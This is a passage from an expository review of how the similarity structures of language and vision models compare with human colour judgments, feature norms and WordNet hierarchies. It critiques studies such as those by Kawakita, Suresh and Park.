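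Image networks also reproduce some of this structure. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) computed vectors for 100 hues, evenly spaced around the colour wheel found in image-editing software, and found that the vectors formed a closed loop. The greens were bunched together, which the paper attributes to language categories. However, equal steps on that wheel do not look equally large to people, and much of its green range looks nearly the same. The bunching could therefore come from perceived similarity as well as from the word "green".

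Igali and Shamoi compared eleven image networks with a model of human colour naming. The model is based on a survey of 2,496 people and lets a colour belong partly to several of 86 categories. They measured how well each network matched the model on the 330 Munsell chips, before and after removing what CIELAB distance could explain. Two masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing parts of images, scored about 0.67 before the correction and 0.46 after it. No other network scored above 0.58 before or 0.28 after.

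The masked autoencoders were trained without captions or labels, so a network can match human colour names well without language in training. But the naming model uses a formula to compute its categories from a colour's red, green and blue values, and training a network to reconstruct pixels encourages it to preserve those values. The match may therefore depend on the format of the images. Removing the effect of CIELAB doesn't remove the human element, because CIELAB and the naming model both describe human responses to colour.

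The choice of human standard can change which network ranks best. Igali and Shamoi report that Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared sixteen networks with people's judgments of colour similarity, and that CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, came closest. In Igali and Shamoi's own comparison with colour names, the CLIP networks did clearly worse than the masked autoencoders.

### Ratings from codes and frequencies

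In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of two sounds, colours or flavours between 0 and 1. They described each pair in text and averaged ten ratings per pair.

| Sense | What the model read | Correlation with people | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
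| Pitch | Frequencies in hertz | 0.92 (GPT-4) | 0.90 |
| Loudness | Levels in decibels | 0.89 (GPT-3.5) | – |
| Colour | Hex codes | 0.89 (GPT-4) | – |
| Consonants | Phonetic symbols | 0.57 (GPT-4) | 0.46 |
| Taste | Names of flavours | 0.54 (GPT-3.5) | – |
| Timbre | Names of instruments | 0.42 (GPT-3.5) | – |

These are Pearson correlations. The last column shows how well the ratings from one half of the participants predicted those from the other half. Marjieh and colleagues could calculate this only for the two datasets they had collected themselves.

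Each prompt also contained three human ratings as examples, always the same three for a given sense. These may have helped the models use the scale as people do, though they are a small part of the data. A larger concern is that four of the datasets, including the one for colours, came from published studies, so the human ratings may have been in the models' training data. This cannot explain the results for pitch and consonants, because those data were new.

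The physical measurements probably explain much of the match for loudness. The eight tones ranged from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels, and a model that subtracted one tone's level from another's would probably do well.

#### The colour wheel

The colours came from a 1954 study by Gösta Ekman, in which people judged the similarity of 14 colours with wavelengths from 434 to 674 nm. Marjieh and colleagues converted the wavelengths into hex codes, which specify how much red, green and blue light a screen should emit, and extended the set to 23 colours to cover more of the colour wheel. Multidimensional scaling of GPT-4's similarity ratings for these colours reproduced the wheel.

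GPT-4 received the colours as hex codes, so its input never included the wavelengths. Hue forms a loop in these codes, because changing the amounts of red, green and blue one at a time leads from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red. GPT-4 could have derived the circle from the codes without learning it from what people write about colours.

GPT-4 was also trained on images, but this gave it no particular advantage with colour. It improved on the average of the other two models by 0.15 for colours, compared with 0.16 for pitch and taste.

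#### The pitch spiral

For pitch, Marjieh and colleagues used 25 tones spanning two octaves in semitone steps. Raising a note by an octave, or 12 semitones, doubles its frequency. In both people and the models, similarity fell as two notes moved further apart, but rose sharply at exactly 12 semitones. People therefore find middle C more similar to the C an octave above it than to the B just below that higher C, although the B is closer in frequency. Scaling placed the notes on a spiral with one turn per octave, so that each note lay directly above the same note an octave lower.

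Whether this departs from physics depends on the physical measure. Each tone people heard contained ten frequencies, the note's own and its next nine multiples. The lower C contains 1 to 10 times its own frequency, and the upper C contains the even multiples of that frequency from 2 to 20, so they share five frequencies. The lower C and the B share none. Under a measure that compared the tones' full spectra, the octave would therefore also be especially similar. For these sounds, human judgment departs from the order of the notes' frequencies but not from every physical measure. Pure tones, which have a single frequency each, would better test whether people judge octaves similar for reasons other than shared frequencies.

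The models were given only the frequency of each note, so they could not have used the overlap. They could have recognised a ratio of 2 to 1 and drawn on the many texts that call this an octave and give both notes the same letter. GPT-4 mentioned octaves and ratios when asked to explain its pitch ratings. The people who gave the ratings had presumably grown up with the same note names, so text about music is a source they share with the models.

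### Matching colours without labels

RSA requires knowing in advance which items in the two matrices correspond. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) instead had a computer work out which colours corresponded from two unlabelled dissimilarity matrices.

A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose that people rate the difference between red and orange as 2, red and blue as 6, and orange and blue as 7. Another system has three unlabelled items, with a difference of 7 between X and Y, 6 between X and Z, and 2 between Y and Z. The only perfect match is X for blue, Y for orange and Z for red. For larger sets, the method looks for the assignment Γ that minimises

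Σ (D<sub>ij</sub> − D′<sub>kl</sub>)² Γ<sub>ik</sub> Γ<sub>jl</sub>

Here D<sub>ij</sub> is the difference between items *i* and *j* in one matrix, D′<sub>kl</sub> is the difference between *k* and *l* in the other, and Γ<sub>ik</sub> is the weight given to matching *i* with *k*. A colour counts as correctly matched if its largest weight is on the same colour in the other matrix.

In the human data, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness rated differences among 93 colours from 0 to 7. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same colours, given as hex codes, with no human ratings in the prompt. The table compares each source's ratings with those of the people with typical vision.

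| Source | Spearman correlation | Colours matched correctly, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB (red, green and blue values) | 0.60 | 5 |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 |

Guessing would match about one colour correctly. GPT-4 and CIELAB have similar correlations, but only GPT-4's structure was close enough to people's for the method to identify nearly every colour. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 did not simply compute a distance from the hex codes, which could have explained the colour wheel.

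The result is weaker evidence against CIELAB than it appears. A perfectly even circle looks the same after any rotation, so the method could match each colour with its neighbour and fit just as well. Only small irregularities in the circle can distinguish the correct match. The method also compares the sizes of the differences, whereas Spearman's correlation uses only their order. People and GPT-4 both answered on a scale from 0 to 7, where very different pairs bunch together at the top, while the CIELAB distances had no such limit. Some of GPT-4's advantage may therefore come from using the same scale as people. Transforming the CIELAB distances first, as Abdou and colleagues did, would show how much.

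Kawakita and colleagues also note that GPT-4's ratings do not show how it represents colour internally. When they gave a version of GPT-4 colour patches instead of colour codes, its ratings matched people's slightly less well.

### Whose similarity

The results for people with red-green colour blindness show how much the standard depends on the observer. Their colours could not be matched reliably with those of people with typical vision, and only one of the 93 colours matched GPT-4's. If Kawakita and colleagues had used this group as the standard, GPT-4 would have scored no better than chance. *Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of matching to compare colour similarity judgments between people.

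In the metamer example, someone without M cones would rely on L cones alone, so 100 units of yellow, 180 units of green and 180 units of red would all produce a response of 90 and look the same. Someone with typical vision could easily tell them apart, though neither observer would be wrong about the light.

Colour similarity differs for other animals. Most birds have four types of cone, so a bird might see a difference between the yellow light and its metamer. Bees see ultraviolet light, which people cannot, but see red poorly. A network that matched human colour similarity perfectly would therefore be a bad match for a bee's.

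Language also affects how people and models name colours. Russian has separate basic words for darker blue (*sinij*) and lighter blue (*goluboj*). Marjieh and colleagues asked 103 English speakers, 51 Russian speakers and the GPT models to choose one of 15 colour names for each of the 330 Munsell chips. When GPT-4 answered in Russian, it divided the blues, using *sinij* for 18 chips and *goluboj* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. The hex codes were the same in both languages, so physical colour alone cannot explain the answers.

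GPT-4's colour names still matched those of English speakers clearly less well than names from a separate laboratory study did. On a measure of agreement between groupings, where 0 is chance and 1 is identical, GPT-4 scored 0.59 and the laboratory study 0.73 to 0.75. Kawakita and colleagues note that the close match they found may be partly because their participants came from an English-speaking region and GPT-4 presumably trained mostly on English text. The octave effect may also vary between groups of listeners, since Marjieh and colleagues describe it as a tendency of Western listeners.

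### Whether colour depends on human responses

On a view associated with the philosopher John Locke, being yellow is having the power to look yellow to normal observers. If that is right, similarity in colour is similarity in how things look, and CIELAB or people's ratings give the correct target structure for colour. A match with human colour similarity would then be evidence about the world, and not only about people as assumed so far.

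Metamers support this view. The lights that look a certain yellow have nothing obvious in common except their effect on the eye, so it is hard to say what makes them the same colour without mentioning eyes. People also don't seem to be making a mistake when they find violet similar to red, whereas someone who thinks whales are closely related to sharks is wrong about their ancestry, which doesn't depend on how anyone sees them.

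Other philosophers identify colours with physical properties, such as the way a surface reflects light, and point out that a tomato does not stop being red in the dark. They can accept that people group certain reflectances together because of how human eyes work. But they have difficulty explaining similarity among hues, because they must show why violet is close to red without appealing to how the two look.

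If colour depends on human responses, we can learn more about colour from a good match with human judgments than a physicist might allow, but we still have to specify which humans. GPT-4 would have captured colour as typical observers see it, and people with colour blindness would have a different structure. CIELAB would be only an approximation, since its correlation with people's ratings was 0.71. A match also wouldn't show whether the model's states represent colours or the way people talk about them.

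Research on people blind from birth makes that last distinction less clear. Abdou and colleagues cite findings that these people have a striking understanding of which colours are alike, which they must have learned largely through language. Few would deny that they know something about colours.

If a network is trained on full spectra, with no human names or ratings, nothing in its training would lead it to treat the yellow light and its metamer as alike. If colour depends on human responses, as this view holds, such a network could represent light more precisely than human eyes do and still get the colours wrong.

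## Lists of features that people give for concepts

Feature norms consist of statements that people make about concepts, such as that cows have hooves. Anyone can check that statement by looking at a cow, whereas a rating of how alike violet and red look is hard to check against anything except other people's ratings. Researchers turn feature norms into a similarity matrix by counting the features that two concepts share. The matrix depends on which of the many true statements about each concept people chose to make, although it can look like a world structure because most of the statements are true and nobody has to judge similarity.

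### How researchers make feature norms

The feature norms that Ken McRae and colleagues published in 2005 became the standard set. About 725 people listed features for 541 living and nonliving things, such as dogs and chairs, with 30 people describing each one. McRae and colleagues kept a feature only if at least five of the 30 had listed it.

*The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (Devereux, Tyler and colleagues, 2013) added a set for British English. The 123 participants worked online, and again 30 people described each concept. Participants saw a word such as "zebra" and gave at least five features, choosing an opening such as "is", "has" or "made of" and typing the rest. The first version covers 638 concepts and includes every feature that at least two people listed, so researchers can set their own cut-off.

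People express the same idea in different words, so the answers need a lot of editing. Devereux and colleagues used software to remove words such as "really" and to split "has a long neck" into "has a long neck" and "has a neck". They then merged synonyms by hand, such as "made of cloth", "made of material" and "made of fabric". Each merger can make two concepts more alike, because features described in different words now count as shared.

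Each concept's vector is its row in the table, which holds one count for each feature. The cosine between two concepts' rows is their entry in the similarity matrix.

These counts give popular features far more influence than rare ones. In the first tally for "turtle", 23 people mentioned the shell, 18 mentioned swimming, 8 mentioned the colour green, and only one mentioned cold-bloodedness. If the counts for "tortoise" were the same, the shell would add 23 × 23 = 529 to the sum of products and cold-bloodedness would add 1. A cut-off of two mentions would remove cold-bloodedness.

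The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain's *Property Norms* also includes precomputed cosines, so a researcher can test a network against them without making, or even noticing, any of these decisions. But the decisions matter. When Devereux and colleagues compared their similarity matrix with one from McRae's norms, using the same cut-off and the 415 concepts in both sets, the Spearman correlation was only 0.62. In each of the ten largest categories, concepts were also more alike in the newer norms. A network that correlated at 0.62 with either set would match it about as well as the other group of people does. This is only a rough guide to the reliability ceiling, since the two groups differed in nationality and the researchers used different methods.

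### What people leave out

Suppose people list three features each for a whale, a shark and a cow. The table uses 1 for a listed feature and 0 otherwise, instead of counts.

| Feature | Whale | Shark | Cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the sea | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swims | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is large | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has sharp teeth | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives milk | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Eats grass | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Has hooves | 0 | 0 | 1 |

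When the feature vectors contain only ones and zeros, the cosine is the number of shared features divided by the square root of the product of the two concepts' feature counts. The whale and the shark have three features each and share two, so their similarity is 2/√(3 × 3) = 0.67. The whale and the cow share none, so their similarity is 0.

Whales and cows also breathe air, are warm-blooded and have four-chambered hearts, but people seldom list these features. Adding them gives the whale and the cow six features each, three of them shared, and raises their similarity to 3/6 = 0.50. The similarity of the whale and the shark falls to 2/√(6 × 3) = 0.47, because the whale now has more features that the shark lacks. The whale is therefore now more similar to the cow than to the shark.

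It would be a mistake to conclude that the longer list gives the correct order. Other true features can change it again:

| Features included | Whale-shark | Whale-cow |
|---|---|---|
| The three listed for each animal | 0.67 | 0 |
| Also breathes air, warm-blooded, four-chambered heart | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Also has a backbone | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Also has fins | 0.63 | 0.53 |

All three animals have backbones, and the whale and the shark have fins. The arithmetic does not determine when to stop adding features. A biologist interested in ancestry has reason to give the heart more weight than the fins, but that reason comes from knowing how the features evolved. So a list of true statements does not by itself provide a world structure.

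The features people list reflect what they consider characteristic. According to *Principled connections guide semantic feature production*, people asked about scissors often think of cutting but tend not to think of handles. The paper's explanation is that people list features they regard as belonging to a normal member of the kind. People also leave out what everyone takes for granted. In norms that 810 Argentine students produced for 400 concepts, "has lungs" does not appear for any of the 129 living things. What people consider characteristic also varies between places. Many participants in McRae's study listed polka for "accordion" and none listed tango, while the reverse was true in the Argentine norms.

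Researchers leave out features too. Devereux and colleagues removed features that name a broader category, such as "is a bird", before calculating similarities, because psychologists don't usually treat them as true semantic features. That rule would remove "is a mammal", which some people would probably list for a whale. Adding it to the original lists for the whale and the cow would raise their similarity from 0 to 0.25, still well below the 0.58 for the whale and the shark.

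One remedy is to ask people whether each feature is true of each concept. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Siddharth Suresh and colleagues describe norms of this kind from Leuven, Belgium. After 1,003 people had listed features for 295 animals and artefacts, four raters checked every combination of concept and feature, which took hundreds of thousands of judgments. The raters would have considered "breathes air" for the whale if anyone had listed it for any animal, but a feature that nobody listed for any concept would still be missing.

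### Predicting listed features from word vectors

Devereux and colleagues made their norms partly for computational linguists, who were building programs to extract features from text and could use human lists as a "ground truth". As they discuss, a program might correctly extract "lives in sea" where the norms have "found in ocean", and a simple comparison would mark it as wrong. Publishing the wordings that people used helps with this, but a program would still get no credit for a correct feature that people never listed, such as "has a four-chambered heart" for the whale.

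In *Are Distributional Representations Ready for the Real World*, Lucy and Gauthier (2017) tested word vectors like FastText's against two sets of human feature norms. Several standard kinds of vector failed to capture many of the perceptual features that people find salient. Abdou and colleagues report that the vectors captured these features less well than encyclopedic facts and category membership, and that studies of later language models found much the same. Lucy and Gauthier also found that the missing features were associated with errors in predicting word similarity, which they took as a reason to train models on more than text.

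These failures are better evidence about a model's knowledge of the world than a success would be. Lemons are yellow whether or not anyone lists the colour, so a model that cannot predict it lacks a fact about lemons. But a model that predicts the listed features well may have learned which facts people tend to mention.

The pattern of errors also fits the idea that norms and text both contain what people find worth saying. When asked to describe a lemon, people say that it is yellow, but writers have little reason to mention this to readers who already know. Encyclopedic facts and categories appear in text more often because readers may need them. On this explanation, the vectors fail where people find different things worth saying in the two settings.

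### One set of concepts, three tasks

If a similarity matrix from feature lists describes how people organise concepts, other ways of asking people about the same concepts should give a similar matrix. Suresh and colleagues tested this for 30 concepts from the Leuven norms, 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They compared the feature lists, which came from Dutch speakers in Belgium, with two sets of judgments by American online workers. For one set, 18 people made the triplet choices described earlier. For the other, ten people rated the similarity of all 435 pairs of concepts from 1 to 7.

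Suresh and colleagues turned each set of answers into a three-dimensional map, then compared the maps in pairs by measuring how much of the variation in distances on one map the other explained. Feature lists and triplet choices shared 96 percent of this variation, feature lists and pair ratings 84 percent, and triplet choices and pair ratings 72 percent. The human maps agreed well across two languages and three tasks.

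They gave the same tasks to GPT-3, which is now several generations old. They asked it five times to list the features of each concept, which produced 580 different features. They then asked it whether each feature was true of each concept. The table shows how much of the variation in the human maps each GPT-3 map accounted for.

| GPT-3's task | Human feature lists | Human triplet choices | Human pair ratings |
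|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists, after checking | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Triplet choices | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Pair ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3's pair ratings also accounted for less than half of the variation in its other two maps. Suresh and colleagues conclude that such a model may have no stable "core" of concepts behind its answers, since it computes each word's vector from the surrounding text.

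The results better support a narrower conclusion, that GPT-3's incoherence comes mainly from its pair ratings. Its checked feature lists accounted for 72 percent of the variation in its triplet map, the same as the lowest figure between any two human tasks. GPT-3 may have been bad at using a seven-point scale. GPT-4, a later model, gave colour ratings that closely matched people's in the study by Kawakita and colleagues, so this weakness may not be general.

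The 96 percent agreement between the human feature lists and triplet choices may also be less impressive than it looks. Both separated tools sharply from reptiles and showed comparatively little structure within each group, so this one obvious difference may account for much of the match, as with the sketches of birds, dogs, cars and chairs. A set of 30 reptiles would be a harder test.

### Rating every word on the same features

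Researchers can also avoid the problem of unlisted features by choosing the features in advance and asking people to rate every word on all of them. The Glasgow and Lancaster norms were collected this way and include ratings of how strongly people experience a thing through particular senses and movements.

Xu and colleagues compared language models with these norms in 2025. According to *The Grounding Gap* (2026), the models matched people closely on dimensions unrelated to the senses or movement, but less well on sensory and motor ones. An earlier preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment* (2023), found the same pattern. It suggests that learning from language alone can give a model knowledge of emotion and salience but leaves its sensorimotor knowledge "impoverished". It also suggests that partial access to the senses might be enough for human-like concepts.

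These ratings reduce one kind of human selection but depend on people in another way. Unlike whether a whale has fins, how strongly someone experiences a whale through touch is a fact about that person, and most raters will never have touched one. A model that matched these ratings perfectly would have learned a lot about human experience, but not necessarily anything more about whales.

Newer models also differ from people in open-ended feature lists. *The Grounding Gap* repeated two feature-listing experiments with 21 models and found a large and consistent gap in how people and models describe abstract concepts. Earlier research had found that people describe such concepts with many features drawn from the senses, social life and emotion. The gap is in what the models wrote, but the activations of Gemma models did contain components related to these kinds of experience. The researchers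 found them with sparse autoencoders, which split an activation vector into components that are easier to interpret.

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) examines whether larger models match people's ratings better. Twenty people and five language models rated 766 Mandarin nouns and verbs on ten dimensions, including perception, movement, space, emotion and animacy. The researchers then compared the dimensions rather than the words, using a matrix that shows, for example, how far the words that score high on movement also score high on perception.

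Models ranked as larger tended to match the human matrix better, but rank accounted for only 16 percent of the variation in the match. The ranking is uncertain because OpenAI has not published the sizes of its GPT models, and Hong and colleagues treat it as a rough order of capability. Much of the trend may come from GPT-3.5, which ranked smallest and matched people worst of the five models.

The match with people's ratings improved with rank on eight of the ten individual dimensions, all except emotion and animacy. A flat trend can mean that larger models are no better or that the smaller ones already did well. But Hong and colleagues also report that, once they had included brain recordings from people telling and hearing stories, people and models differed most on animacy, emotion and social content. This is hard to reconcile with the preprint's suggestion that models can learn about emotion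 from language alone. The studies used different words, models and measures, so they may not conflict.

### Whether a model's lists reflect its activations

Psychologists can infer how people organise concepts only from behaviour, such as the features people list. Researchers studying an open language model can also examine its activations, and so check how much its behaviour reveals about how it organises concepts.

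*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) did this for eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 5,000 common English nouns. In a free-association task, a model was given one noun and produced five associated words, 126 times for each noun. In a forced-choice task, it was given a noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it, repeating this until all the other nouns had been covered. Together the tasks took more than 17.5 million trials.

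The researchers turned the models' answers into vectors, much as with feature norms, and gave less weight to words that the models produced for almost everything. They compared the similarities between these vectors with the similarities between the models' activation vectors. They averaged over all layers, so the scores do not depend on choosing the best layer.

| Compared with a model's activations | Mean correlation |
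|---|---|
| Average activations of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText word vectors | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| Activations of BERT | 0.11 |

Free association is more like listing features than the forced-choice task is, but it revealed much less about the model's activations. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this to the answers rarely overlapping. When a model can respond with any word, two nouns may share almost no associates, so their similarity is close to zero even if their activations are similar. The whale and the cow had a similarity of zero for the same reason. The forced-choice task avoids this by making the model consider every possible partner.

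If human memory is similar in this respect, feature norms may miss much of how people organise concepts, as well as many facts about the things themselves. Researchers cannot check this in the same way because they have no equivalent of activation vectors for a person's concepts.

### Norms written by language models

Feature norms take a great deal of human work, much of which language models can do. According to Suresh and colleagues, several studies have used models to generate feature lists, including one by Hansen and Hebart in 2022 that used GPT-3 to describe objects. Other studies have used models to check features, or have split the listing between models and people. Schiekiera and colleagues mention a set of English word associations that three language models produced.

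Testing a language model against norms generated by another language model is circular, as is testing a network on odd-one-out judgments predicted from CLIP. Suppose the model that generated the norms wrongly marked whales as having gills. In the original three-feature lists, adding gills to the whale and the shark raises their similarity from 0.67 to 0.75. A second model trained on text from the first may make the same mistake and score higher than a model that correctly treats whales as having lungs.

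Among the eight models that Schiekiera and colleagues tested, the similarities in one model's activations correlated at 0.74 with the average of the other models, much more closely than with the model's own answers. Good agreement between a new model and norms that another model wrote may therefore show only that language models resemble one another. People still influence these norms indirectly, since they wrote the text that both models learned from. McRae's norms have also been available online since 2005, so a model that produces human-like features may partly be repeating published lists.

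The most obvious argument for having a language model write feature norms is that it costs less than asking people, but it also makes it practical to check features that people would never list. GPT-3's lists for a set of 30 tools and reptiles gave 786 matches between a concept and a feature, and checking every concept against every feature raised this to 7,845. A complete table could include features that human lists omit, such as warm blood and four-chambered hearts, and so describe animals more accurately than human norms do.

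That depends on the answers being right, and GPT-3 seems to have answered yes very readily. The 7,845 matches fill 45 percent of the table. If each feature applied only to reptiles or only to tools, and GPT-3 had answered yes to every reptile feature for every reptile and every tool feature for every tool, the matches would have filled 50 percent and included errors such as snakes having shells. Suresh and colleagues do not report how many of the answers were true.

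A better argument for model-written norms is that they can match human ones. GPT-3's checked feature lists accounted for 89 percent of the variation in the map made from human lists, more than people's pair ratings accounted for in their own triplet choices. That may be good enough for predicting which concepts people will find similar. But the result comes from 30 concepts in two very different groups, and researchers most want model-written norms for concepts that have no human norms to check them against.

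Researchers can reduce the circularity by having people check a random sample of the entries and reporting how many were wrong. They can also check factual features against reference works, for example by using a zoology textbook to check whether whales have gills.

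## Word hierarchies, folk classifications and the evolutionary tree

Devereux and colleagues removed statements such as "is a bird" before calculating similarities from their feature lists. WordNet, a database of English words, consists largely of such statements. The psychologist George Miller started it at Princeton University in the mid-1980s. He and his colleagues grouped words with the same meaning into entries and linked each noun entry to a more general one, so that "shark" leads up through "fish" and "vertebrate" to "animal", and eventually to "entity".

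Unlike a similarity rating, a link from a category to a broader one can be true or false, since whales are mammals however much they look like fish. But a distance calculated from WordNet also depends on which entries lexicographers included and how many levels they put between them.

### Measuring distance in WordNet

The simplest measure is path length, the number of links on the shortest route between two entries. The route from "whale" to "cow" has ten links. It goes up through "cetacean" and "aquatic mammal" to "placental", then down through "ungulate", "even-toed ungulate", "ruminant", "bovid", "bovine" and "cattle". The route from "whale" to "shark" also has ten links, although it goes up as far as "vertebrate".

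Zhibiao Wu and Martha Palmer proposed a measure in 1994 that takes account of how specific the shared entry is:

similarity = 2 × depth(shared entry) / (depth(*a*) + depth(*b*))

Depth is an entry's level in the hierarchy, counting "entity" as 1. "Placental" is at depth 11, "whale" at 14 and "cow" at 18, so the similarity of whale and cow is 22/32 = 0.69.

| Pair | Lowest shared entry | Path length | Wu-Palmer similarity |
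|---|---|---|---|
| Whale-horse | Placental | 7 | 0.76 |
| Whale-cow | Placental | 10 | 0.69 |
| Whale-shark | Vertebrate | 10 | 0.64 |

Wu-Palmer similarity separates the cow from the shark, but both measures put the whale closest to the horse, although whales are more closely related to cows. WordNet doesn't class whales as ungulates, so it has no entry that covers whales and cows but not horses. It also has more levels between "ungulate" and "cow" than between "ungulate" and "horse", which makes cows seem further from everything else.

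The top levels of WordNet are less like a zoological classification than its animal categories are. *Roget's Thesaurus as a Lexical Resource for Natural Language Processing* (2012) quotes Miller doubting that people could agree on words for such abstract concepts. *Conceptual Analysis of Lexical Taxonomies* describes "Entity" as a catch-all class that included anticipation and imaginary places. A network that matches WordNet's animal categories may therefore have captured some biology, but matching the top levels mainly means capturing how a few lexicographers sorted abstract words.

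### ImageNet's labels

ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train VGG and many other classifiers, takes its categories from WordNet. Its makers searched the web for pictures matching WordNet's nouns and paid people to check each match. About 120 of the usual 1,000 classes are breeds of dog, while horses have one class, "sorrel".

A classifier trained on these labels has already received part of WordNet, so a match between its representations and WordNet is partly circular. The labels determine which photographs belong together and how finely each kind of thing is divided. They do not include the levels above the classes, because standard training treats the 1,000 classes as an unordered list and penalizes mistaking a beagle for a dalmatian as much as mistaking it for a teapot. If the network's activations still put beagles nearer to dalmatians than to teapots, the likely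 reason is that dogs look alike.

In 2017 Bilal Alsallakh and colleagues found that image classifiers mostly confuse classes that belong to the same group in the class hierarchy. Early layers could separate broad groups after a little training, while later layers took much longer to develop features for particular classes. The labels did not tell the classifiers how the classes were grouped, so this is evidence that photographs alone contain much of the hierarchy.

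Networks trained without labels provide a more direct control. Talia Konkle and George Alvarez (2022) trained such networks on altered versions of photographs, using a method much like SimCLR, and the networks still tended to represent photographs of the same category similarly. They also predicted activity in the human visual system about as well as networks trained with labels did.

This control removes the labels but keeps the photographs, which people had collected by searching for WordNet entries. A network trained on ImageNet without labels still sees 120 breeds of dog in roughly equal numbers, usually with one animal in the middle of the picture. Training on video that nobody had sorted by category would also remove WordNet's influence on the choice of images.

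The uneven choice of classes also affects the score. About 400 of the 1,000 classes are animals, and around 9 percent of all pairs of animal classes are pairs of dog breeds. WordNet places nearly all of these pairs close together, so a network that finds dogs similar to one another will do well on this part of the test regardless of where it places whales.

### Categories that people name

People's similarity judgments of objects can also depend heavily on named categories. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2017) compared AlexNet and VGG-16 with human judgments of 92 pictures of people, animals, and natural and manufactured objects. Sixteen people arranged the pictures on a screen, placing similar ones close together. They were not told what kind of similarity to use, but 15 of them reported arranging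 the pictures by category.

Fifteen other people then wrote down visual features and categories for the pictures, such as "eye" and "animal", and 14 more judged which of these labels applied to which picture. After merging labels that nearly always went together, Jozwik and colleagues had 120 features and 114 categories. For each label, two pictures either matched or differed. The researchers reweighted the labels, and the units of each network layer, to fit the human arrangement. They used 84 pictures for fitting and the other eight for testing, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every pair.

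The category labels predicted people's judgments better than any layer of either network. The exception was a model that used only the narrowest categories, such as "great dane", and predicted the judgments poorly. Adding a network layer to the full category model never improved its predictions. The full model nearly reached the reliability ceiling.

In both networks, the last layer matched people best. It produces the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, whose labels come from WordNet. Jozwik and colleagues suggest that those classes may not be the ones that matter most to people, and that training on categories such as faces and animals might improve the match. Both networks are old, and later ones trained on captions agree with people more closely on other tests.

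The category model was likely to score well against this target, because people named its categories and people also sorted the pictures largely by category. Those categories need not match natural groups. In this study people put humans and other animals in separate clusters, whereas a biologist would put humans among the apes. WordNet includes both views. Its entry "person" sits beside "animal" under "organism", while "homo", the human species, comes under "primate".

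### WordNet in the geometry of language models

Language models are not trained on WordNet's labels the way image classifiers are, so a match with WordNet might suggest that they learned the hierarchy without those labels. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) reported such a match in Gemma, an open model from Google, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. The published version a year later added LLaMA-3.

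Park and colleagues' evidence comes from the last step of a language model, where it chooses the next word. The model multiplies the activation vector for the text so far by a stored vector, called an unembedding, for each word in its vocabulary. A larger product makes that word more likely. Park and colleagues first "whitened" the unembeddings, shifting and rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. They then estimated a vector for each of 957 WordNet concepts from the unembeddings of the words that come under it.

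Park and colleagues predicted that the vector for "mammal" would equal the vector for "animal" plus a second vector perpendicular to it, because moving the activations from "mammal" towards "bird" should change which animal the model writes about without changing how likely it is to write about an animal. In Gemma, the parent vectors and the added vectors were close to perpendicular across the WordNet hierarchy. They also showed the cosine similarities between concept vectors next to WordNet's path lengths, with a shuffled version as a control.

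#### Right angles without a hierarchy

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis on concepts that should not have this structure: a set of emotions and a set of nonsense categories, each containing about 100 unrelated objects. Both sets gave the same right angles, and so did a matrix of random, untrained unembeddings. Joy and sadness were also at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

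Their explanation is that whitening makes the word vectors almost perpendicular to one another. This is easy in a space with 2,048 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

A small example shows why this produces the pattern. Suppose the words "dog", "sandwich" and "running" have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a made-up category containing all three has their average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), as its vector. The step from the category to "dog" is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The dot product of this step and the category vector is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the two are at right angles even though the category is meaningless.

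Kiho Park replied that high dimensions alone do not explain the result. When he paired each concept with a random parent, the right angles disappeared. They returned when he shuffled the unembeddings but kept the child's words inside the parent's list. For example, a "child" might contain dog, sandwich and running, and its "parent" those three words plus France and scientist.

Both of Park's results fit the small example. If "dog" is not among the parent category's three words, and its vector is at right angles to all of theirs, the cosine is −0.5 instead of 0. The right angles therefore depend mainly on whether the parent's list of words includes the child's list. The researchers took those lists from WordNet, so finding the right angles is weak evidence that the model groups the words the same way.

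The comparison with path lengths has a similar weakness. If all word vectors were at right angles to each other, the vectors for a 10-word concept and a 40-word concept containing it would have a cosine of √(10/40) = 0.5, because the same 10 words went into both. A harder test is whether a vector estimated from most animal words also picks out the animal words that were left out. A meaningless list of words would fail that test, because nothing would connect the missing words to the rest.

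#### Hierarchy from word counts

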